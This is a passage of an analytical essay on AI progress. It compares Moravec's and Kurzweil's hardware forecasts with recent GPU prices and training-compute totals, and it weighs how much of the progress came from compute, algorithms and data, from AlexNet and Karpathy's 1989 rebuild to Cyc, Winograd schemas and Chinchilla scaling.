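Moravec's $1,000 was in 1990s money. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions about his predictions, converts $1,000 in 1998 to about $2,229 today, while adjusting by the US consumer price index gives roughly $2,000. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, at a list price of $1,999. Its peak speed is about $1.05 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, almost exactly Moravec's figure. The full cost was higher, because the card needs a computer around it and many buyers paid more than the list price, but Moravec had allowed another five years. The twenty doublings from 100 MIPS in 1997 took 28 years, or about 17 months each.

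(The interview list also calls an older Moravec forecast "remarkably accurate". In 1988 he had predicted about $10^{13}$ operations per second for $1,000 by the 2030s. That forecast looks too cautious, since Legg mentioned a PC with two high-end graphics cards that was already doing about $10^{13}$ in 2009.)

The units are in doubt because Moravec wrote about instructions, not FLOPs. An instruction can be any step in a program, such as fetching a number, comparing two numbers or jumping to another part of the code, while a FLOP is an arithmetic operation. A graphics card reaches its peak by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which doesn't help a program that has to decide at every step what to do next. An ordinary processor with 16 cores, each finishing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles per second, does $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ instructions per second, so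 by this measure home computers are still 300 times too slow.

Moravec knew about this difference. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS when it played chess but at a thousand MIPS as a general-purpose computer. However, FLOP/s seems the fairer unit for his forecast, because he had derived the $10^{14}$ from edge detection in images, which is repetitive arithmetic that graphics cards do well.

The comparison again depends on precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts 32-bit operations, but notes that AI developers typically train with lower precision, which is faster. To compare chips that favor different formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations by the number of bits in each number. AI chips sold at the end of 2025 averaged $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ of these bit-operations per second for each dollar. Dividing by 8 gives $1.75 \times 10^{11}$ 8-bit operations,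 so $2,000 buys $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ of them per second, or half as many 16-bit operations. Both figures exceed Moravec's number. However, an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so $2,000 would have covered only about one-thirteenth of its price.

The memory part of the forecast failed. Moravec expected computers to keep about one megabyte for each MIPS, as they had for decades, which would give the brain-scale machine $10^{14}$ bytes. This matched his estimate for the brain, with 100 trillion connections storing about one byte each. The RTX 5090 has 32 billion bytes, about 3,000 times less. Moravec had warned that machines with too little memory for their speed seem fast but can run only small programs, which fairly describes what happens when people try to run large language models at home. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, would fill eleven of these cards at two bytes for each of its 175 billion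 adjustable numbers.

Kurzweil's price curve did much worse. His $1,000 in 2005 dollars is about $1,650 in 2025 dollars. At the average price-performance in Epoch AI's data, that bought $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ 8-bit operations per second. He had projected $10^{16}$ by then, and thought specialized chips might reach that around 2020. Google's TPU v6e, the best value in the data, falls short of $10^{16}$ by a factor of 13, even at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners.

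Kurzweil wrongly expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. At this rate $10^{16}$ comes in about 2034. According to AI Impacts, he expected $10^{17}$ for $1,000 in the early 2030s and $10^{26}$ by the mid-2040s. Reaching the second figure would now require performance per dollar to nearly quadruple every year for twenty years. In 2009, Legg found some evidence for Kurzweil's accelerating growth but correctly thought it unlikely to last much longer.

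This also weakens Kurzweil's claim that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter. He thought that needing a thousand times more computation would cause a delay of about eight years. At 49 percent growth a year, the delay would be seventeen years.

### Thirty years of learning

A brain-equivalence estimate leaves out the cost of producing a mind, and this proved to be the expensive step. A person learns for about thirty years before doing the most demanding intellectual work, and thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds. At Moravec's rate, that amounts to

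$$10^{14} \times 10^9 = 10^{23}$$

operations. IBM's Blue Gene/L, which had passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005, would have needed about twelve years to do this many. To train GPT-3, it would have needed 38 years. So a computer could be as fast as a brain, on Moravec's estimate, and still be useless for making one by the methods that eventually worked.

Epoch AI estimated most of the totals below from details such as a model's size, its training data and the chips used, or from test scores when the developer had disclosed too little. The last column divides each total by $10^{23}$.

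| Model | Year | Training total, FLOP | Thirty-year lifetimes at Moravec's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 3 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 210 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 640 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ | 1,500 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 2025 | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 4,600 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 5,000 |

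The GPT-3 total is well established, but Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Leading companies no longer publish their totals, and outside estimates for the biggest models of 2026 reach about $10^{27}$ FLOP.

With the other brain estimates, the same thirty years come to $10^{25}$ operations at Kurzweil's $10^{16}$ per second, and $10^{26}$ at Bostrom's upper figure. GPT-4 used about twice the first total, and Grok-3 used between four and five times the second. Anyone who had done this multiplication in 2005 would have had a decent idea of how large training runs would become, as forecasters working from brain estimates did in 2020, but a much worse idea of what a given run would produce. GPT-3 used three lifetimes' worth of computation and was nowhere near AGI. One possible reason is that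 evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, and the thirty-year total doesn't include that work. Another is that the training methods were less efficient than a child's learning.

Running GPT-3 took far less computation than training it. GPT-3 does about two operations per adjustable number for each piece of a word it writes, or $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations per piece. At ten pieces a second, which is faster than most people read, it uses $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. A single copy would have to write at that speed for 2,800 years to match the computation OpenAI used to train it.

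Moravec had at least foreseen the division of labor. One of his factory computers, running at $10^{17}$ operations per second, would get through the thirty years in twelve days. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Dividing Epoch AI's total by that time gives about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, roughly 25,000 times the speed of Moravec's brain-scale machine. His factory computer was only 1,000 times as fast as that machine, so his ratio was too small by a factor of about 25.

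Even the training total omits some of the compute needed to develop a model, because developers run many experiments before they settle on a final version. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but probably took more to develop once the experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. When Hanson pressed him in 1998, Moravec said that discoveries need plenty of "lottery tickets", which in this kind of research are experiments that use compute.

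### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's latest figures. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and chips have given 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. These figures cover somewhat different periods, but they fit together well:

$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2.$$

On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper chips for one-quarter. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the smaller factor, cheaper chips.

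OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, after a training run that used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3's. If OpenAI had never spent more on a training run than it spent on GPT-3, it could not have afforded GPT-4's until about 2031, assuming price-performance improved by 49 percent a year throughout.

Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of the run by 1.53, and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Faster chips again account for about a quarter of the total growth. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for years will release a model made with outdated methods and chips. Epoch AI thinks training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up for it with more chips.

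The growth in cost is less certain than the growth in compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that costs grew 2.6 times a year, with a range from 2.1 to 3.2, when it priced each run at cloud rental rates. Those rates gave costs about twice as high as a detailed estimate did, because big developers usually own their chips or rent them under private deals. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run rose about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is only a doubling each year. However, his chart covers only models for which Epoch AI has cost estimates, so it may have missed the most expensive recent ones. Even if costs only doubled each year, bigger budgets would still have contributed more than cheaper chips, accounting for about 63 percent of the growth from the two combined.

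### The $1,000 condition

Moravec set his $1,000 condition because he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial human. Twenty million dollars in 1998 is about $40 million now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so by then companies were spending about that much on a single training run.

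Moravec was wrong to assume that an expensive computer would produce only one artificial worker, since he also expected manufacturers to train a robot once and copy the result into many others. If a company spends $500 million training a model that 100 million people use, the training costs $5 per person. The company also has to pay to run the model, but it can do this on shared computers and charge for each use, so users don't each need their own $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain.

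He also knew of fields where the price of computers had not held researchers back. Oil companies and intelligence agencies had regular access to the largest machines for pattern analysis because the returns were so high. He treated these as exceptions, since AI research was usually short of money. Once language models looked profitable, that was no longer true of the field as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI across the industry at close to $1 trillion a year.

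Events happened in nearly the reverse of the order Moravec expected. He thought cheap brain-scale computers would come first and that a robot industry would then take a decade or more to give them minds. Instead, GPT-4 was in use almost two years before a $2,000 graphics card reached $10^{14}$ operations per second. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models that run on consumer hardware match the performance of the best AI models within about a year.

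## How much of the progress came from compute and how much from algorithms?

Compute probably contributed somewhat more than better methods to the progress of language models up to 2023, but methods may have contributed more since then. Nobody can give an exact split, because many of the best methods work well only on large computers, and developers using older methods would have wasted much of today's compute.

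### Old methods on new chips

Since 1998, researchers have tested handwriting programs on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. By 2010 the best programs were elaborate, and the plain neural networks of the 1980s had fallen behind. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested much larger versions of these plain networks. They trained them with backpropagation, an old method that traces each error back through the network and slightly adjusts every connection to reduce it.

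Their biggest network had five layers of units between the image and the answer, with 12 million adjustable numbers. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with the previous record of 39. A graphics card made this possible by running backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Training took 114.5 hours and would have taken more than six months on the processor alone.

A margin of four digits could be luck, but it is impressive that a plain method matched the elaborate ones. Size clearly helped, since a network one-ninth as large made 49 errors. Besides hardware, the record depended on a fairly recent technique. On every pass, the group stretched and twisted the training images afresh, which gave the network a practically endless supply of examples. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues,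 2011) reported 31 errors from a combination of several such networks.

Cireşan and colleagues also explained why nobody had already stumbled on the benefit of more layers, as Brooks had assumed somebody would have. Training a big network with many layers took weeks or months on a standard computer, so researchers couldn't tell whether such networks failed or just needed more time.

The 2012 ImageNet contest was a harder test. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labeled examples, with five guesses for each photograph. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million adjustable numbers for five to six days on two graphics cards (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural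 Networks*, 2012).

AlexNet's basic design came from the 1980s, but it had some new parts. The one its builders ranked highest was a simpler kind of unit, which passes on its input $x$ if it is positive and otherwise gives zero:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x).$$

Networks of these units learned several times faster than networks of older units, so the new unit helped about as much as a chip several times as fast. The builders wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without the new unit. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, making it harder for the network to memorize its examples.

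Two of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's tests compare hardware and methods fairly directly. A second graphics card let them double the number of pattern detectors in the network, which lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. A new way of balancing the strength of neighboring units' signals lowered it by the same amount. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, they said the deep networks of the 1980s had disappointed people because the networks needed far more labeled data and "hugely more computation".

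### New methods on an old network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then improved it with what researchers had learned since. The network had only 9,760 adjustable numbers. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

He kept the network about the same size but changed how it measured its errors and how it corrected them. He also shifted the training images by up to one pixel, and added dropout and AlexNet's simpler units. (The original images seem to have disappeared, so he used MNIST digits shrunk to the same size.)

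| Version of the 1989 network | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
| --- | --- |
| 1989 methods, 7,291 training images | 82 |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 training images | 54 |
| Modern methods, 7,291 training images | 32 |
| Modern methods, 50,000 training images | 24 |

Modern methods alone cut the errors by about 60 percent, and more data alone cut them by a third. Once the network had the modern methods, though, the extra data removed only eight more errors, probably because shifting the images had already provided some of the variety that new images would add.

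The modern methods would have worked in 1989, although training would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. Finding them would have been much harder, because a researcher who tried 50 variations one after another would have needed nearly 600 days. The same 50 runs take about five hours on Karpathy's laptop.

Karpathy eventually ran out of easy improvements. He tried a miniature transformer for images, but it couldn't match the old design at this size. Several other important inventions help only in much larger networks, so he concluded that going much further in 1989 would have required a bigger computer.

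### Measuring algorithmic progress

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured algorithmic progress by tracking how much training compute it took to match AlexNet. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they found that this compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. A chip that doubled in speed every two years would have become 11 times faster in that time.

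Language models are harder to compare because developers rarely aim for exactly the same score. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues used more than 200 models to fit an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, amount of training data and year. They counted as algorithmic progress any improvement over time that size and data could not explain. On this measure, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months.

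Raw compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude in the same period. The 22,000-fold gain from algorithms is 4.3 orders of magnitude, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for 62 percent of the progress and algorithms for 38 percent.

Ho has since become more doubtful about the estimation method. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he points out that the equation assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the equation can't cleanly separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of the estimate. The original estimate was about 3-fold a year, and with updated data its 95 percent range runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

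A simpler approach is to plot only the models that reach a certain score and draw a line through their compute totals, but this can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed about equally well, although OpenAI had used roughly one-fifth of the training compute. If methods improved fivefold every month, they would improve by

$$5^{12} \approx 244{,}000{,}000$$

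times in a year. Most of the difference was presumably already there before either company released its model.

Ho's best guess is now that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. This includes gains from better data and from training done after a model has learned to predict text. He finds the figure hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They appeared almost six years apart, so at 10-fold a year their methods should differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million.

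### Gains that appear only at scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT removed or replaced one algorithmic improvement at a time in a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a kind of network researchers commonly used for language before the transformer. All the changes they tested produced a combined gain of 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. They then included other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each piece. This brought the total to 76 times, far below 22,000.

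Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by training networks of different sizes. As compute increased, the transformer's error fell faster than the LSTM's, so the advantage of switching kept growing. Suppose, for illustration, that an old method's error falls in proportion to $C^{-0.08}$ and a new method's in proportion to $C^{-0.10}$, where $C$ is training compute. The new method can match an old one that uses compute $C$ with an amount proportional to $C^{0.8}$. Its efficiency gain is therefore proportional to

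$$\frac{C}{C^{0.8}} = C^{0.2}.$$

A thousand times as much compute then makes the same invention four times as valuable. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable AI models, the method's measured efficiency rises by a third each year even with no new inventions.

The researchers extended their own curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical total for a notable model in 2023, and found an overall gain of 3,360. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between making models larger and training them on more text contributed another 3.7. All other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, a decade of new methods gave a gain of only about 20, less than the 32 that Moore's law would give.

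Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline model. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM, but remains twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), therefore calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact of the method. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the correction to model size, new learning algorithms have probably contributed less than a factor of ten since 2018.

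The MIT group's largest network had only 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the group had to extrapolate by a factor of about 100,000 to reach the scale of recent models. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and a similar effort might have improved large LSTMs. But Karpathy's miniature transformer fits the same pattern, since it also showed no advantage at a tiny size.

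### How much was better data?

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), saying that developers had moved from messy web pages to carefully filtered text and examples generated by other models. He also thought new algorithms had recently begun to contribute more.

Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained small models with combinations of the two and gave them fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of improvement were worth a factor of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes.

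Multiplying these figures gives a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han changed both the data and the recipe, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over six years. So the gains overlap, as they did in the MIT experiments.

The result may not apply to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large model can use much rougher text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers would have to train a large model on the same pages many times.

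| Estimate | Years | What had to stay the same | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's performance on photographs | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Test scores of small models | 1.57-fold |
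| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | Recent | General ability, all stages of training | 10-fold |

The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher figure. It is about how little compute later developers need to match what someone else has already achieved. Commenters disputed the number, and one thought 60 was too high but 3 too low.

### What falling prices measure

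Prices have fallen even faster than most of these estimates imply. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* tracked what users pay to run a model that reaches a given test score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other scores and tests, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 per year, with the fastest drops in the most recent year.

These figures combine cheaper chips, better methods and companies' pricing decisions. A company can make a given test score cheaper just by cutting its profit margin. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After limiting the comparison to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed a fall of about 3-fold a year to algorithms.

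Byrnes thinks that most of that 3-fold fall comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. But the 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so a saving that looks like an improvement in methods depends partly on another developer's compute.

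Byrnes also tried to divide up a fall in training costs. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later Karpathy's program nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is a fall of about 600-fold, which Byrnes split roughly as

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600.$$

Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, guessed that, on a logarithmic scale, 28 percent of the progress came from cheaper hardware, 25 percent from better learning algorithms, 14 percent from engineering that makes better use of the chips, and 33 percent from better data. By these guesses, algorithms account for 25 percent of the progress if counted alone, and 72 percent if engineering and data count as algorithms too.

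Engineering gains are easy to count twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60 percent of the time, then buys many more, and communication between them lowers that to 40 percent. If its engineers get it back to 60 percent, they make training 1.5 times as efficient. But an outsider who had already assumed that all the new chips were busy 60 percent of the time would be wrong to multiply their estimate by a further 1.5.

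### Dividing the shared credit

Carl Shulman, who had questioned Legg's confidence in 2009, argued in comments under Yudkowsky's 2021 essay that hardware deserves most of the credit. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. More compute also let researchers run more experiments and made methods that need large computers worth using, so Shulman wanted to credit the resulting software gains partly to hardware.

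Vanessa Kosoy objected that algorithms can keep improving even if the number of researchers stays constant. Ten people who double the efficiency of their methods every year will improve them a thousandfold in ten years. Slow growth in the number of researchers therefore can't show that algorithms mattered less.

Shulman agreed that if compute and labor had always grown together, nobody could tell which mattered more. He thought sudden changes in one of them would be more informative, such as the arrival of graphics cards that ordinary programmers could use. Cireşan's record is a good example. Programmers had to disguise their calculations as graphics operations until 2007, when the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a language much like ordinary C. Within three years, an old learning method had set a new record. But CUDA is software, which makes it hard to divide the credit strictly between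 compute and algorithms.

The essayist gwern takes the argument about experiments further in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive neural networks years earlier on existing supercomputers, and the results would have justified the expense. But finding those techniques would have taken many failed attempts on those machines, which nobody would have paid for, so researchers had to wait until an attempt cost almost nothing. On this view, even inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference.

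That seems too strong. Karpathy's methods would have cut the 1989 network's error by 60 percent on the computer LeCun had. In chess, as another commenter told Shulman, the modern program Stockfish beats historical programs on equal hardware, unless the hardware is too old to have enough memory to load it. But gwern's argument fits the mistake about model size. Developers followed the wrong rule from 2020 to 2022. The mistake made little difference in smaller models, and finding it took a series of very expensive training runs.

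Patel and Han make an equally good argument in the other direction, that better model designs mattered mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. As models get larger, the corrections made during training can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and the chips can run out of memory. Much of the research on model design has gone into preventing these problems, and little of its benefit shows up in tests on small models.

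The MIT group's extrapolation suggests that an LSTM trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP would do no better than an early transformer trained with about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, making up that difference takes about four years. A field that had kept the LSTM would therefore have been about four years behind in 2023, and the gap would have been growing.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the progress needed both more compute and better algorithms. Compute grew 4.1-fold a year, or about 4,750-fold between 2017 and 2023. The methods of 2023 were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM when both were run at 2023's scale, but only about 150 times as efficient at 2017's scale. The table measures each result by the compute that 2023's methods would need to match it, and compares it with an LSTM trained in 2017.

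| What changed after 2017 | Growth in effective compute by 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Only methods | 150-fold |
| Only compute | 220-fold |
| Both | 730,000-fold |

If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to a factor of about 33,000. The actual figure is 22 times as large because the new methods were worth more at the larger scale. On a logarithmic scale, compute alone accounts for 40 percent of the growth, methods alone for 37 percent, and the remaining 23 percent required both. Crediting that shared part entirely to one of them raises compute's share to 63 percent or methods' share to 60 percent.

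These percentages depend on a long extrapolation and leave out most of the gains from better data. The 37 percent for methods also includes everything researchers discovered by using compute, so Shulman would probably attribute some of it to hardware.

The balance may have shifted since 2023. Ho notes that AI has recently improved a lot in a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. He guesses that methods and data together contribute 10-fold growth in effective compute a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows 5-fold a year. On these figures, methods and data would account for 59 percent of the growth in effective compute, or anywhere from 30 to 71 percent across Ho's range.

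## Did knowledge and structure have to be built in?

Knowledge and structure mostly did not have to be built in. Language models learned from web text much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat's staff had spent decades typing into Cyc, and single networks trained on a lot of data did better than the systems AGI researchers had designed part by part. But people still had to supply knowledge as labels, text or problems with checkable answers. Developers have also started adding memory, tools and planning around the network, which slightly resembles the older designs.

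### ImageNet

AlexNet's win in the 2012 contest depended on the labeled photographs in ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, started in 2007. A leading contest of the time used only 20 categories of object. Li wanted thousands, and took them from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning. She later recalled a colleague telling her that she had taken the idea much too far. Programs were still bad at telling 20 kinds of object apart, so it was hard to see who would use a collection with thousands.

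The labor also looked impossible. Li's group planned for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, and wanted about three people to check every image. At two images per second, that takes

$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2} = 6 \times 10^8$$

seconds, or 19 years for one person who never sleeps. The group got around this by hiring tens of thousands of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In 2009 it presented 3.2 million labeled images, to little attention, and the collection later grew to about 14 million.

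Faster chips could not have replaced this work. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images, or 50 parameters per image. With only 10,000 images, it would have had 6,000 parameters per image and could have memorized them. But ImageNet would not have helped much in 2002, because researchers had no graphics cards they could easily program.

### Common sense without Cyc

ImageNet still needed people to label every picture, and Lenat thought language needed much more help than that. In 1995 he wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not resolve ambiguous sentences, but that anyone who knew a few things about, for example, police and demonstrators could do so easily.

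In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of such sentences. One is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to say what is too large, and the answer changes if "small" replaces "large". Guessing gets half the questions right, and people should get nearly all of them.

In a 2016 contest, no program did much better than guessing. In May 2019 a network trained on general text, and then on similar puzzles, got 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 percent (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*). Neither network had been given a list of facts about objects such as suitcases.

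Kocijan and colleagues don't regard this as proof of common sense. They think the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was right when he warned in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of question without solving the problem of understanding.

Better evidence comes from having a language model write down common sense. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 produce 6.5 million statements about everyday causes and effects, such as that a person who learns to type fast probably took typing lessons. Each statement cost about a tenth of a cent, compared with six cents in a collection written by people. Some were wrong, so West and colleagues trained a second program on human judgments to filter those out. The filtered collection was larger, more varied and more accurate than the human one.

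Cyc cost far more. Liu (2025) estimates in *Obituary for Cyc* that its roughly 30 million assertions took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or nearly $7 per assertion. An assertion in Cyc can be worth much more than a sentence from GPT-3, because Cyc can reason from it. A single rule about biological classification saved the staff from entering about a hundred million statements that one kind of animal is not another.

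But Lenat's plan depended on Cyc learning faster as its knowledge base grew, and there is little sign that it did. After 1995 his staff entered an average of about 15,000 assertions per person per year, only about 50% more than before, even though the knowledge base grew thirtyfold. In 2001 Lenat still expected Cyc to have 100 million assertions by 2007.

Cyc also had trouble reasoning with its knowledge. It had 20 specialized reasoning programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes language models, reported that Cyc's general-purpose reasoner, meant as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The staff had switched it off about ten years before the paper. Lenat and Marcus also conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad enough and that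 it conversed less well than ChatGPT.

Cycorp is still in business. MIT Technology Review reported in 2016 that Cycorp's commercial partner was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies, and the company now offers its software for hospital operations and supply chains. Few outside researchers ever built on Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because the system was closed. That could explain Cyc's lack of influence, but Cycorp's own staff had full access and didn't get Cyc to learn by itself either.

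Lenat and Marcus still had a good argument, which is that people rarely write down what everybody knows. In 2023 they asked ChatGPT whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and it answered wrongly. Models still make such mistakes. *BrainBench* (March 2026) tested eight leading models on 100 brainteasers that people find trivially easy, and the best model scored 80.3 percent. But it attributes the errors to shortcuts that usually work rather than to missing knowledge. If that is right, typing in more facts would not help much.

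### Models starved of text

Even when developers trained models on the web, they used too little of its text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From 2020, most developers followed a rule that a project with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many large models were therefore trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

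Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that with ten times the compute, model size and the amount of training text should each grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla at DeepMind with the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on more than four times as much text. It clearly beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests.

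| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Developers turned this into a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so the best size for GPT-3's budget follows from

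$$6 \times N \times 20N = 3.1 \times 10^{23}.$$

This gives a model with about 51 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times too large and was trained on less than a third of the text it should have had.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted an equation for a model's error in predicting text:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is the error that remains for any model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the last is the error added by its limited training text. With the published values, Gopher's limited size added about 0.05 to its error and its limited text added about 0.25. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the equation in 2024 and got a smaller difference, but limited text still added more than twice as much error as limited size.

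But there was already enough text. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens are roughly a trillion words, about as many as Google had collected when Halevy, Norvig and Pereira wrote their essay in 2009, thirteen years before Chinchilla. Nobody knew how to train such a model then, and the fastest supercomputer of that year would have needed ten years to do it. A mistake about how to allocate compute, rather than a lack of text, held models back in 2020.

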